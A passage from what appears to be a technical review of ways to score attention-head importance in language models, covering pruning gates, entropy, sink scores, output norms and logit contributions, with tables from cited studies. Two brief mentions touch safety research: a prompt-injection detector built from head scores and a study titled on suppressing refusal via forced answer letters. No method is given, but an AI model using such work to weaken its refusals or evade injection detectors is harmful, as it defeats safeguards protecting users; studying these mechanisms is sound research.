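where r is the factor by which perplexity may rise. They set r = 1, so the first term is zero as long as the gated model does at least as well as the intact one. Within that limit, only the penalty acts, and it keeps closing gates. In the toy model, this would close E and one of A and B, for a loss of 0.5. Closing C as well would raise the loss to 1.5, above the intact model's loss of 1, and the small λ of 0.0001 could not make up for that.

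The gates were trained for 1,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested on a separate part of it. The comparison baseline removed the same number of heads at random.

| Model | Heads closed | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, gated | Perplexity, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 |
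| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 |

GPT-2-XL predicted the text better with 61% of its heads removed, and retraining the weights can't explain the improvement. Removing the same number of heads at random ruined the model, so the choice of heads clearly matters. But the gates were trained on text from the same collection. Choosing which of 1,200 heads to close mildly specialises the model for that kind of text, and the gain probably comes partly from closing heads that are useful for other kinds.

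Other results in the same paper fit this reading. Gates trained on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, closed a different set of heads, 558 of them in GPT-2-XL. The heads closed by the WikiText gates also helped the model recite its training data. Given a 32-token prompt, the intact GPT-2-XL could recite 5,540 training passages word for word, but with those heads closed it could recite only 473. Removing heads at random cut the number further, to 330, but did so by severely damaging the model's predictions in general.

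The difference between the WikiText and LAMBADA sets may be partly due to chance rather than the task. Nam and colleagues got very different sets from the same model and task by changing the seed, so two fits on WikiText alone might also disagree. Repeating each fit with several different seeds would show how much of the difference comes from the text and how much from chance.

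## Attention entropy, confidence and output size as cheap indicators

Every score described so far needs extra runs with heads removed, a backward pass, or a training run. Researchers can also score heads from an ordinary forward pass, by measuring how a head spreads its attention or how large a vector it writes. These scores need no labels and take little more compute than running the model. But none of them uses the loss, so they measure what a head does and are only indirect evidence of how much the model depends on it.

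### Five measures and what they leave out

In the table, N is the number of token positions, aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j, vⱼ is a value vector, and rᵢ is the head output before the output matrix W. The norm ‖v‖ is the length of a vector v, that is, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Score | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ln aᵢⱼ | Which tokens get the attention, and what the head takes from them |
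| Confidence | (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ aᵢⱼ | The same, and how the remaining attention spreads |
| Sink score | (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ₁ | Sinks at other tokens, and the size of the first token's value vector |
| Value-vector norm | (1/N) Σⱼ ‖vⱼ‖ | Which value vectors the head attends to |
| Head-output norm | (1/N) Σᵢ ‖rᵢ‖ | The output's direction, and whether it changes with the input |

Attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have an entropy of 0.83, out of a maximum of ln 3 = 1.10 for three tokens. The maximum grows with the number of tokens, so some researchers divide the entropy by it. The sink score also depends on the length of the text. In a model where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly has a sink score of 0.29 on a text of 10 tokens and 0.007 on one of 1,000.

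In models with grouped-query attention, the value-vector norm also gives every head in a group the same score.

Suppose ordinary tokens have value vectors of length 5, while the first token and one full stop have value vectors of length 0.05. The table compares the measures for four heads at one position late in a long text.

| Head | Entropy | Confidence | Weight on first token | Average value norm | Output norm |
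|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention on the previous token | 0 | 1 | 0 | About 5 | 5 |
| All attention on the first token | 0 | 1 | 1 | About 5 | 0.05 |
| Half on the first token, half on the full stop | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 | About 5 | At most 0.05 |
| Half each on two words with opposite value vectors | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0 | About 5 | 0 |

The previous-token head and the first-token head both have entropy 0 and confidence 1, but only the previous-token head writes a large output. The sink score separates these two heads, but it is middling for the head with two sinks and does not identify the head whose value vectors cancel. Only the output norm shows that three of the four heads write almost nothing.

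### Why researchers disagree about low entropy

Low attention entropy can mean that a head attends to exactly the relevant token, or that it picks out nothing useful. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, treat low entropy as a sign of a specialised head and try to keep such heads when pruning. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, instead flag a head as possibly inactive when its entropy falls below a threshold.

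Some low-entropy heads are specialised and others are idle. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head must attend somewhere even when no token is relevant to it. It can do this harmlessly by concentrating most of its attention on a token with a near-zero value vector, which also gives it low entropy. Entropy alone therefore cannot separate a model's most specialised heads from its most idle ones.

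High entropy is also ambiguous. A head that attends evenly to everything could be averaging useful information or just adding noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues decided against treating high entropy as a sign of inactivity because heads in early layers often attend evenly, and early layers tend to matter.

### Large weights on nearly empty tokens

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) gave the first careful measurement of this effect. Earlier work had found that many heads in BERT attend heavily to the separator, a token that marks the end of a passage, and that changing those attention weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. One proposed explanation was that a head attends to the separator when its usual function doesn't apply to the input.

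Kobayashi and colleagues measured ‖aᵢⱼWvⱼ‖, the length of the vector that a head adds to position i because of token j. On 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, the separator received large weights but contributed little. The rank correlation between the weights and the lengths ‖Wvⱼ‖ was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary words. This fits the idea that attention to the separator is a no-op.

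In BERT, common words also tend to contribute less because their vectors are shorter, not because they receive less attention. Across the vocabulary, rarer words tended to have longer vectors Wv (ρ = 0.75), but rarity had almost no relation to the attention a word received (ρ = 0.06). A rare word with a moderate attention weight can therefore contribute more than a comma with a large one.

### Confidence and relevance in a 2019 translation model

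Voita and colleagues introduced confidence as a score for attention heads and compared it with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction backwards through a network.

1. Start with the logit of the token that the model ranks highest, and call this number the total relevance.
2. Pass each neuron's relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what each input added. If a neuron's value is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, the two inputs account for 60% and 40% of it. A relevance of 5 then splits into 3 and 2.
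3. If a neuron feeds several later neurons, add up the relevance it gets from each. The total stays the same from layer to layer.
4. On reaching the layer of interest, add up the relevance of all the numbers in each head's output and divide by the total for the layer's heads. Average the result over all the tokens that the model generates.

The method needs no gradients, but Voita and colleagues ignored non-linear activation functions when passing relevance back. Shares also become extreme when inputs nearly cancel. If two inputs add 10 and −9 to a neuron, its value is 1, so their shares are 1,000% and −900%. The scores add up to 1 within each layer, so they cannot show that one layer's heads matter more than another's.

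In each encoder layer, a few heads had much higher relevance than the rest, and these were mostly the confident heads. Voita and colleagues judged this agreement by eye and gave no correlation. Heads that attend to a neighbouring word ranked high in both relevance and confidence, and each had an average confidence above 0.8.

The one clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which had low confidence. It attended to the rarest words in a sentence, and all four translation models that Voita and colleagues trained had a similar head. In the model trained on film subtitles, for sentences with at least one fairly uncommon word, this head gave its largest weight to the rarest word 66% of the time and to one of the two rarest 83% of the time.

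Confidence measures only the size of a head's largest attention weight, so it can be low for a head that selects its target consistently but doesn't give it most of its attention. If rare words have long vectors in translation models, as they do in BERT, even a modest weight on a rare word could carry a lot of information.

Confidence may have worked well elsewhere partly because Voita and colleagues excluded the end-of-sentence token, which they did not consider a real word. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in their translation model this token tended to receive heavy attention while contributing a small vector. Excluding it prevents heads that do little from scoring as confident just because they attend to it, so the heads that still score highly are more likely to be specialized.

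### Combining entropy with a gradient score

Choi and colleagues combine entropy with the Taylor score of Michel and colleagues. They rescale both across the model's heads so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then compute

score = α × T + (1 − α) × (1 − H)

where T is the rescaled Taylor score, H is the rescaled entropy and α is a weight between 0 and 1. They remove the heads with the lowest scores. The table gives BERT's average result on eight language tasks, where the intact model scores 86.80.

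| Heads removed | Random | Lowest entropy first | Lowest Taylor score first | Lowest combined score first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.67 | 86.01 | 86.42 | 86.50 |
| 30% | 79.59 | 73.64 | 84.47 | 85.20 |
| 50% | 69.82 | 66.44 | 79.50 | 81.43 |

When 30% or 50% of heads were removed, removing the lowest-entropy heads first did more damage than removing heads at random, which implies that many of BERT's concentrated heads matter. At 10% it did slightly less damage than random removal, though the difference of 0.34 points may be noise. If it is real, the very lowest entropies may belong to idle heads that attend almost entirely to the separator token. Choi and colleagues did not report removing only the high-entropy heads, which would show how well entropy alone works in the direction they use it. Guo and Sheridan's gradient-norm score also guided pruning better than entropy did.

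The combined score beat the Taylor score by 0.08, 0.73 and 1.93 points. Choi and colleagues chose α separately for each task and pruning level, and an α close to 1 gives nearly the same ranking as the Taylor score, so the combined score could hardly do worse. The 15.2% gain they highlight comes from a single task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the score at 50% pruning rose from 59.5 to 68.5. In Llama 2 7B, the method raised average accuracy on five tasks by up to 10.5% relative to the Taylor score.

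Their explanation for the gain is less convincing. They object that the Taylor score depends only on a head's output and its gradient, so two heads with very different attention patterns can score the same. But removing a head affects the model only through its output, so if two heads write the same vectors into the same layer, removing either does the same damage, wherever they attend. Entropy can still help if it correlates with something the Taylor score misses, such as the curvature of the loss.

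The formula also raises the scores of idle heads. With α = 0.5, a head that attends only to an empty token has T = 0 and H = 0 and scores 0.5. A head with a Taylor score of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.8 scores only 0.4, so it would be pruned first. In a model with many sink heads, adding entropy this way could make pruning worse.

### Removing heads that attend to the first token

In models that generate text, the usual attention sink is the token that marks the beginning of the text. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested whether heads with high sink scores are dispensable. They computed each head's sink score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, then removed one head at a time and measured accuracy on the same test.

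Sok and colleagues removed individual heads from Gemma 3 4B (272 heads), Llama 3.1 8B (1,024) and Qwen3 4B (1,152). In all three, removing a head with a high sink score left accuracy close to that of the intact model. Removing a head with a low sink score had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy, most noticeably in Gemma. They attribute this to Gemma having fewer heads. But many low-scoring heads were dispensable too. A high sink score is therefore decent evidence that a head does little, but a low score is almost no help in judging whether a head matters.

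The rule is less reliable in early layers. Removing heads with fairly high sink scores from Llama's early layers sometimes reduced accuracy. The universal head in Llama's first layer also looks like a sink head, but it did great damage when Bair and colleagues zeroed it. Sok and colleagues' method would not remove this head because it does not prune the first and last layers.

Removing sink heads one at a time can't rule out that the remaining ones compensate for the loss, so removing many together is a stronger test. Sok and colleagues pruned components in order of sink score and compared the results with Wanda-SP's, a method that uses weights and activations. The table shows average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests.

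| Model | Share pruned | Intact | By sink score | By Wanda-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.5% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.5% | 64.9% | 64.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 71.6% | 69.4% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 67.3% | 63.1% | 57.2% |

These results support using the sink score to guide pruning, at least when judged by accuracy, though Wanda-SP sometimes had better perplexity. However, the pruned heads evidently did something that multiple-choice answers don't require. At 12.5% pruning, Qwen3 4B lost less than a point on the multiple-choice tests, but its accuracy on GSM8K, where it has to write out solutions, fell from 86.1% to 31.7%.

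The sink score also depends on the model using an ordinary softmax. Some proposed designs add a constant to the softmax denominator, so a head's weights can sum to less than 1 and the head can attend to nothing. In such a model, every head might have a low sink score, and the score could no longer rank them.

### Twelve scores on fourteen models

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these measures. They tested twelve scores on 14 Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Six of the scores were the sink score, entropy, the first token's value norm, the average value norm, the last token's output norm and the average output norm. The other six were the same scores divided by their average for the head's layer.

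Dividing by the layer average matters because the scale of these numbers changes with depth. In Llama 3.2 3B, a value norm of 1.0 can be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last. Taylor scores already estimate a change in loss, so there is less reason to rescale them by layer.

For every MMLU question, the researchers scored all the heads on that prompt, zeroed those beyond a threshold and recorded the model's answer. They used seven thresholds per score, chosen to zero between none and about 30% of the heads. They then measured how many heads they could zero using each score while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's. They later repeated the experiment on PIQA, which tests physical common sense, and WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to.

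| Test | Heads zeroed, sink score | Heads zeroed, best of the other 11 scores |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| PIQA | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| WinoGrande | 6.9% | 14.5% |

On MMLU, the normalised output norm (the average output norm divided by the layer average) was the best score for 8 of the 14 models and among the top three for 13. Low entropy was never the best score in any of the 42 combinations of model and test. The sink score did worst in the OLMo 2 models. In OLMo 2 7B Instruct, it allowed 1.5% of the heads to be removed on MMLU, compared with 19.5% for the normalised output norm.

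The averages in the table overstate how well the alternatives perform, because they use the best of eleven scores for each model, chosen after the results were known. A comparison with one fixed score is fairer. For the three models where Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report the normalised output norm separately, it removed 8.6% of the heads on average, compared with 2.6% for the sink score, so the advantage holds but is smaller in absolute terms.

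The heads that make up the 12% also change with every prompt, so there is no fixed set to delete. A head that is inactive on a history question may be active on a programming one. Skipping the inactive heads saves little time, because the model must compute a head's output before its norm can be measured. The tests all needed only one forward pass per answer. In longer generations, one wrongly removed head could spoil all the text that follows.

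The twelve scores also flagged quite different heads. On 100 educational web texts in Llama 3.1 8B, with each threshold set to flag about 10% of the heads, the two most similar selections shared about 73% of their heads (an overlap of 0.58). These came from the average output norm and the last token's output norm, which measure nearly the same thing. Apart from the sink score's normalised version, no score shared more than 19% of its heads with the sink score. Two random selections of this size would share about 10%.

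The thresholds help explain why the sink score did badly in OLMo 2. To flag 15% of the heads in the Instruct model, the researchers had to set the sink-score threshold at 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA. The MMLU threshold flags heads that give as little as 8% of their attention to the first token, which is too little to make them sink heads. OLMo 2 models also use a second token as a sink, which the score ignores. The equivalent thresholds for the normalised output norm were nearly the same on both tests, at 0.457 and 0.435 of the layer's average.

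Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured the output before the matrix W, arguing that W mixes the heads and can make their contributions cancel. But the norm of a single head's output doesn't reflect cancellation between heads, whether it is measured before or after W, and only the norm after W measures what reaches the residual stream. The choice made little difference in practice, since scoring after W removed 8.3% of the heads in the same three models and scoring before W removed 8.6%.

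They also found that further training, such as training to follow instructions, barely changed the distribution of head scores. But the distribution would look the same if two heads had swapped scores, so this doesn't show that individual heads kept their roles.

### When a large output is useless

Output size is more reliable for identifying idle heads than important ones. The Taylor estimate is the dot product of a head's output with the gradient, which can't exceed the product of their lengths. A tiny output therefore guarantees a tiny estimated effect unless the gradient is huge, whereas a large output allows any estimated effect from zero up to that limit. Unsurprisingly, output norm works well for finding inactive heads, but this doesn't justify using it to rank the important ones.

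A large output can be useless if it is constant. In the earlier two-head example, the average output norms are 10 for head 1 and 3 for head 2, so the norm ranks head 1 higher even though its output is nearly constant. Zero ablation also ranks head 1 higher, but mean ablation does not. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues only zeroed heads, so their test also overrates heads with large, constant outputs. Replacing outputs with their means might reveal these additional inactive heads. Measuring ‖rᵢ − μ‖, where μ is the head's average output, would test for them directly.

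A large output can also point in a direction that no later component uses. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and all later components use only the first. A head that writes (0, 10) has an output with ten times the norm of one that writes (1, 0), but only the smaller output can influence the predictions. In a real transformer, the large output would still affect the rescaling of the final vector. Completely unused directions are probably rare because real models have many later components, but some directions surely matter much more than others.

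Two heads in the same layer can also write large vectors that cancel each other. Removing both would change nothing, but removing only one could significantly harm the model's performance because the other's vector would no longer be cancelled.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that output size was an inconsistent guide. They measured how well each head in their German–English translation model matched words in one language with their translations. Heads that wrote larger vectors tended to make fewer errors when matching the English word the model had just read (ρ = −0.44), but more errors when matching the word it was about to produce (ρ = 0.56). Heads with large outputs were apparently matching the first word at the expense of the second.

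### Scoring what a head writes towards the answer

The direct effect described earlier takes direction into account. It needs a known answer but no backward pass.

*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, a paper by Bouger and colleagues on detecting prompt injection, tests whether combining size and direction works better than using either alone. They removed the six heads that each score ranked highest for attack detection. The classifier then missed 257 more attacks when the score combined size and direction, 161 more when it used direction alone and 117 more when it used size alone. The combined score was clearly better here, although F1 barely changed in any of the three cases.

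The way a head's contribution is measured affects which heads score highly. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) scores heads by how much they raise the logits of the letters A, B, C and D on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. It sums the four logits, so a head scores highly for promoting an answer in letter form, whether or not the letter is right. It also applies the model's final normalisation to each head's output separately. This gives all the outputs a similar length, so a head with almost no output can score as highly as one with a large output in the same direction.

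*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses heads' contributions to the answer's logit to find those that retrieve information from a long text. Earlier methods looked for heads that attend to a word just as the model copies it, so they missed cases where the answer doesn't appear at the place the head attends to. For example, when the answer is "Yuki", a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write a vector that promotes "Yuki". In the paper's illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but adds nothing to the answer's logit, while another gives it only 0.08 and adds 1.3.

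They hide a sentence with the relevant fact in a long text and split each head's contribution by the token it comes from:

φⱼ = u · (aⱼWvⱼ)

Here u is the vector for the correct answer token and aⱼ is the head's attention weight on token j. If the hidden sentence has m of the text's N tokens, the head's score is

Σ φⱼ over the sentence − m/(N − m) × Σ φⱼ over the rest

averaged over the answer tokens in trials that the model got right. A head that promotes the answer equally from every token scores 0, so general preferences for certain words drop out.

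Gema and colleagues tested the ranking on six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They replaced a head's queries with their average, which stops the head from adjusting its attention to the question but still lets its values vary. This is a milder change than replacing the head's whole output. They used ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, to measure how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones. The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.401 with no heads changed.

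| Heads chosen by | 5 heads ablated | 50 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the answer | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copying, best earlier method | 0.406 | 0.292 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating the 50 chosen heads also lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on a test of combining facts from several paragraphs, while performance on stored knowledge and simple arithmetic stayed near normal, so the heads seem specific to retrieval. On two other long-text tests, however, the new method found the most damaging heads in only six of twelve combinations of model and test.

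Part of the improvement comes from comparing the hidden sentence with the rest of the text rather than from measuring what heads write. When Gema and colleagues made the same comparison with attention weights instead of contributions, the result for 50 heads in Qwen3 8B was 0.148. Across the six models, contributions did clearly better than attention weights in three, about the same in two and worse in Gemma 3 27B.

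Choosing heads that raise the answer's logit and then finding that the answer suffers without them risks being circular. Gema and colleagues checked this by ablating the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as raising the answer's logit mainly from outside the hidden sentence, and performance hardly changed. But a head also gets a negative score if it lowers the answer's logit from inside the sentence, and there is no reason to expect that removing such heads would hurt performance. Removing the chosen heads also hurt performance on tests that weren't used to score them, which is better evidence.

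A direct contribution also leaves out a head's effects through later layers, which favours late heads because their outputs pass through fewer layers. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching, which includes those indirect effects, the top ten shared only two heads with the direct-contribution ranking in Qwen3 8B and three in Gemma 3 12B. They therefore treat the top-scoring heads as important as a group and don't claim that each one is important by itself.

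## How scores change with the task, the metric and the inputs

Besides a scoring method, a researcher chooses a metric, which defines what counts as damage, and a set of inputs to measure it on. Changing either the metric or the inputs can change how the heads rank. Scores computed from attention weights use no performance metric, but they still depend on the input text.

### One removal, five metrics

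Suppose a model answers two questions, each with two possible answers. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.55 on the second. Removing head F lowers the first probability to 0.6 and doesn't change the second. Removing head G lowers the second probability to 0.45 and doesn't change the first.

Removing F doesn't change accuracy on the first question, because the correct answer still has the higher probability, 0.6 compared with 0.4. The loss rises by ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. The table gives averages over both questions.

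| Metric | Intact | F removed | G removed | Head that matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% | G |
| Loss on the correct answer | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.45 | F |
| Perplexity | 1.42 | 1.74 | 1.57 | F |
| KL divergence from the intact model | 0 | 0.113 | 0.010 | F |
| Logit difference, right minus wrong | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 | F |

Accuracy reflects only changes that make a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so it gives more weight to heads that matter on borderline questions, while the loss reflects every change. Perplexity always rises with the average loss, so the two rank heads in the same order on the same text. Four of the metrics rank F above G, but by different margins. F does twice as much damage as G when measured by loss and eleven times as much when measured by KL divergence.

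A loss-based score underrates heads that contribute mainly on easy questions, because the loss barely changes while the model remains almost certain of the correct answer. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference and the model's total is 8, removing the head raises the loss by only 0.002. If the total is 1, removing the same head raises the loss by 1. The head's logit-difference score is 2 in both cases.

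The logit difference can miss a head's effect because it ignores every answer except the two it compares. Suppose that in the name task the model gives probabilities of 0.6 to the right name, 0.2 to the wrong name and 0.2 to all other words combined. Removing a head that promotes names in general might change these to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The right name is still three times as likely as the wrong one, so the logit difference stays at 1.10 and the head scores zero, although the loss has risen by 0.69.

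### Closeness to the labels or to the original model

Accuracy and loss compare the damaged model's predictions with the correct answers. KL divergence, as used here, compares them with the intact model's predictions, right or wrong. Li and Janson give an example where these metrics disagree. A model computes a nearly optimal prediction and then adds noise, which changes individual predictions but not the average loss. The part that adds the noise has no importance when measured by loss, but it does when measured by KL divergence, because removing it changes the predictions.

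Scores disagree more sharply about harmful heads. Suppose that removing a head raises the correct answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.9, the reverse of the effect of removing F on the first question. The loss falls by 0.41, so a signed score based on labels ranks this head last. The KL divergence is 0.31, against 0.23 for F on that question, so a score based on closeness to the original model ranks this head above F.

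Li and Janson prefer to measure closeness to the intact model's predictions rather than loss on real text, partly because it gets more information from each example. The expected loss on real text equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the true distribution of next words and the model's predictions. Nobody can observe the true distribution, but if the intact model came close to it, the model's own predictions could stand in for it, and the two metrics would nearly agree. Li and Janson concede that assuming the intact model is this close may be a poor assumption. Larger models have a loss more than 1 lower than GPT-2's, so the KL divergence between the true distribution and GPT-2's predictions must be more than 1. A larger model's predictions would be a better stand-in, but no larger model is available to someone studying the largest one.

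Their stronger argument concerns searches for small sets of heads. A model may do slightly worse on one task because of components that help it on others. A search guided by labels can leave those components out and find a subset that outperforms the full model on that task, even though they affect what the full model does there. Measuring a subset's divergence from the full model's output prevents this, because the full model already has a divergence of zero and no subset can score lower. That is a good reason to use divergence for explaining a model, but it is a drawback for pruning, where removing a head that makes predictions worse is an improvement.

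### Better accuracy with worse perplexity

Sok and colleagues found that metrics conflicted when they pruned four models by sink score, the average attention a head gives to the first token. These are their results with a quarter pruned, alongside those of Wanda-SP, the method based on weights and activations.

| Model | Accuracy, sink score | Accuracy, Wanda-SP | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, sink score | Perplexity, Wanda-SP |
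|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 57.2% | 7.71 | 20.55 | 10.75 |
| Qwen3 4B | 60.2% | 56.5% | 17.31 | 34.87 | 20.52 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.4% | 46.4% | 10.21 | 16.03 | 33.11 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.4% | 57.3% | 10.18 | 13.61 | 24.62 |

For the Gemma models, the sink score does better than Wanda-SP on both accuracy and perplexity. For Llama and Qwen, the sink score does better on accuracy, but Wanda-SP does better on perplexity. The perplexity gap is large in Llama, where the average loss per token rose by 0.98 with the sink score and by 0.33 with Wanda-SP.

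Those columns differ in their inputs as well as their metric. Sok and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles and accuracy on the eight multiple-choice tests. They had computed the sink scores using questions from one of those tests, MMLU. In Llama, the sink score's lead is widest on MMLU, at 52.4% against 34.4%. Without MMLU, the average lead shrinks from 5.9 points to 4.2. So the choice of inputs may explain part of the conflict, but evidently not all of it.

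Tests that require written answers don't settle which metric to trust. With 12.5% pruned, Wanda-SP kept more of Llama's and Qwen's ability to answer trivia questions, in line with its better perplexity, but the sink score kept more of their ability to solve mathematics problems and write code.

In a more extreme case, Sok and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama's layers, starting near the end of the model. Perplexity rose from 7.71 to 1,202, but MMLU accuracy fell only from 65.3% to 52.3%. They conclude that perplexity on a single collection of text is a limited guide to what a pruned model can do. The result is at least as good a reason not to rely on multiple-choice accuracy, because a model only has to score the right option above a few others, and it can do that after losing most of its ability to predict text.

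### Changing only the outcome

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, though in an image model, a masked autoencoder that fills in hidden parts of a picture. They zeroed each of the 128 heads in its decoder, one at a time, and ranked the heads by several outcomes.

One task used Kanizsa figures, in which notched shapes suggest the outline of an undrawn square. Two measures of how accurately the model placed the missing edges gave almost identical head rankings (ρ = 0.924), with 15 of the top 16 heads in common. A third measure, edge strength, agreed only modestly with the other two. The 16 most important heads for a second task, continuing a broken line, included none of the top 16 for edge accuracy, whereas two random sets of 16 would share two heads on average.

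The high agreement may partly reflect shared noise, because both accuracy measures come from the same reconstructed pictures. The low agreement is hard to interpret because the two tasks used different pictures as well as different measures. Li, Lin and colleagues therefore do not claim that particular heads are dedicated to particular tasks.

### From one domain to another

In the oldest check on inputs, from 2019, Michel and colleagues kept the task the same and changed the kind of text. They removed single heads and compared the effects across domains, using the "mismatched" half of MNLI as the new test set for BERT and MTNT as the new test set for the translation model. The effects in different domains had a correlation of more than 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects on one set tended to have the largest on the other. The researchers took this as a sign that the top heads are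 "universally" important.

That word claims too much for two domains of a single task. On the other hand, 0.5 may understate the true agreement, because most of the removals had effects too small to separate from noise. If r₁ and r₂ are the correlations that each measurement would have with a repeat of itself on fresh examples, then

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(r₁r₂)

With r₁ = r₂ = 0.6, a true correlation of 0.9 would be measured as 0.54. A correlation between tasks therefore needs to be compared with the correlation between two samples of the same task. Without that comparison, a low correlation could mean either that the tasks depend on different heads or that the scores are noisy.

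### Fourteen tasks in one large model

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) compared head importance across 14 tasks in OPT-66B, a language model with 4,608 heads. The tasks included science questions, common sense and reading comprehension, with zero, one or five worked examples in the prompt. Ablating the heads one by one for each task was infeasible, so they used the first-order Taylor score.

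Every pair of tasks had a positive rank correlation, significant at p < 0.01. But with 4,608 heads, even a correlation of 0.04 would pass that test, so significance is little evidence of a strong correlation. When prompts contained no examples, COPA and Winogrande, two short common-sense tests, each had their lowest correlation, 0.13, with ReCoRD, which tests reading of long passages.

The correlation of 0.13 between tasks partly reflects how easily these scores shift with the prompt. Even for the same task, rankings made with different numbers of worked examples correlated at only 0.37 to 0.41 on average. The top heads for different tasks can also overlap more than 0.13 might suggest. ReCoRD's top 30% of heads included 71% of COPA's top 30% and 76% of Winogrande's, where chance would give 30%.

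Those overlaps are hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.13. If the tasks shared 71% of their top heads, and their rankings within the top group and within the rest were unrelated, the overlap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.37. For the correlation to fall to 0.13, the rankings within the groups would have to be partly reversed between tasks. That is possible, but odd enough that one of the figures may be wrong.

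Pruning is a more practical test of whether one task's ranking works for another. Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked heads first, using the ranking from the same task, from another task, or from the average over all 14 tasks. On COPA, Winogrande and ReCoRD, the choice of ranking hardly mattered until half of the heads were gone. With 70% removed, using ReCoRD's ranking sharply lowered accuracy on the other two tasks, though this effect faded with five examples in the prompt. Accuracy on ReCoRD at 70% was higher with the average ranking than with its own, perhaps because averaging removes noise.

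They also tested the average ranking on two tasks that had not been used to compute it. It came within one or two points of the task's own ranking on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, but did less well on LAMBADA, the last-word test. Evidently, many of the same heads can be removed across tasks with little harm. Removing low-ranked heads is a weaker test of whether the tasks also depend on the same heads.

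### Removing each task's top heads

In *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on five classification tasks at once, computed Taylor scores for each task and zeroed the top 30% of heads for one task at a time. The table gives the resulting loss of accuracy in points, calculated from their results.

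| Task | Its own top heads removed | Another task's top heads removed (average of four) | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 25.7 | 19.6 | 3.2 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 18.2 | 13.6 | 2.2 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 32.8 | 23.9 | 5.2 |
| AG News (topic of a news story) | 14.5 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 9.6 | 6.6 | 0.8 |

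In all five tasks, removing the task's own top heads did more damage than removing any other task's, which is decent evidence of specialisation. But only AG News depended mainly on its own heads. In the other four tasks, removing another task's top heads did 69% to 76% as much damage on average as removing the task's own, and far more than removing random heads.

Much of this specialisation probably came from training BERT's weights on the tasks. When those weights were frozen and only the output layers learned the tasks, the gap between a task's own heads and other tasks' heads was small for most pairs of tasks. Training the weights as well widened the gap by an average of 6.3 percentage points. In the trained model, the gap was smaller for pairs of similar tasks. These results are better evidence about what happens to heads during training on several tasks than about a general model that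 handles the tasks through prompts.

Li, Wang and colleagues also kept the AG News text but changed the task from naming a story's topic to judging whether two stories had the same topic. They trained models on one version or the other together with QNLI. Removing the top heads for the original version lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 85.9%, while removing those for the paired version lowered it from 94.5% to 56.2%, not far above guessing. Naming a story's topic apparently depends much less on attention than comparing two stories does.

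### Spoken, written and pictured evidence

The highest agreement between inputs comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*. They looked for retrieval heads, which find the relevant part of a long input, in models that take in text, pictures, video and sound. They hid a six-digit number in a long video, either spoken aloud or shown in a banner for one second, and asked the model for it. The two versions were otherwise identical.

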